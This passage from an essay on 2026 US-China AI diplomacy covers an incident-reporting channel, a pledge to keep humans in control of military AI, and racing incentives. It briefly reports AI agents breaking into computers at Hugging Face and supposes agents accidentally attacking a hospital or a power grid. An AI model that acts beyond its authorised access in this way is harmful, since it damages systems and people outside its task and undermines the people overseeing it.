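Trump made that remark at the end of a summit with Xi Jinping in Washington. The two governments had just set up a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue to discuss the technology's risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They promised another exchange by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Trump ruled out sharing the technology itself, saying, "When you're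 leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more.

The September agreement did not specify which incidents a government must report. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

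Bessent described a slightly broader programme in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against "illusions" about the two countries' differences. Trump and Xi held talks in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the US restrictions on rented chips took effect.

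In talks with Trump, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its official account, China promised more cooperation on AI but did not mention chip controls, according to bdnews24's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

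The most specific result was on military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed not to let AI launch a major military operation without human involvement. This seems to go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though a commander who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might satisfy the new agreement. Neither government put it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check.

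Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details or timetable. In September, he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. By early December, there seemed to be no public report that the expert exchange promised for November had taken place.

### Which incentives the agreements change

The incident channel mainly reduces the danger of war by mistake. If an American company's AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power grid, the US government could tell Beijing it was an accident before China retaliated. This would work only if China believed the explanation, and a government that had ordered the attack would give the same one. Regular reports of smaller accidents might make an honest warning easier to recognise.

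Exchanging testing methods could reduce risk-taking, since a trailing state takes fewer risks if it trusts the leader to avoid a disaster. This would work only if officials learned that the other country's companies were more careful than they had thought. After OpenAI's accidents in 2026, Chinese officials might instead learn that American companies are less careful than they assumed. Safety methods can also encourage deployment. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's earlier model, some states took more risks as the technology became safer.

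None of these agreements changes what a state gains by winning. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Neither country has promised to slow down, stop any line of research or let the other inspect its data centres. The agreements give China no access to American technology that it would lose by racing, so they lack the exchange that Stafford and Trager's bargain depends on.

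American officials have also tried to calm Chinese fears directly. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said on 1 December that the United States was not pursuing "the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If Chinese leaders believed him, they would fear an American victory less, and enmity would fall. But the statement required no sacrifice from the United States, and it came two weeks after new chip restrictions. It would be far more convincing if the United States limited its own most dangerous research and let Chinese inspectors check, because that would be hard to fake.
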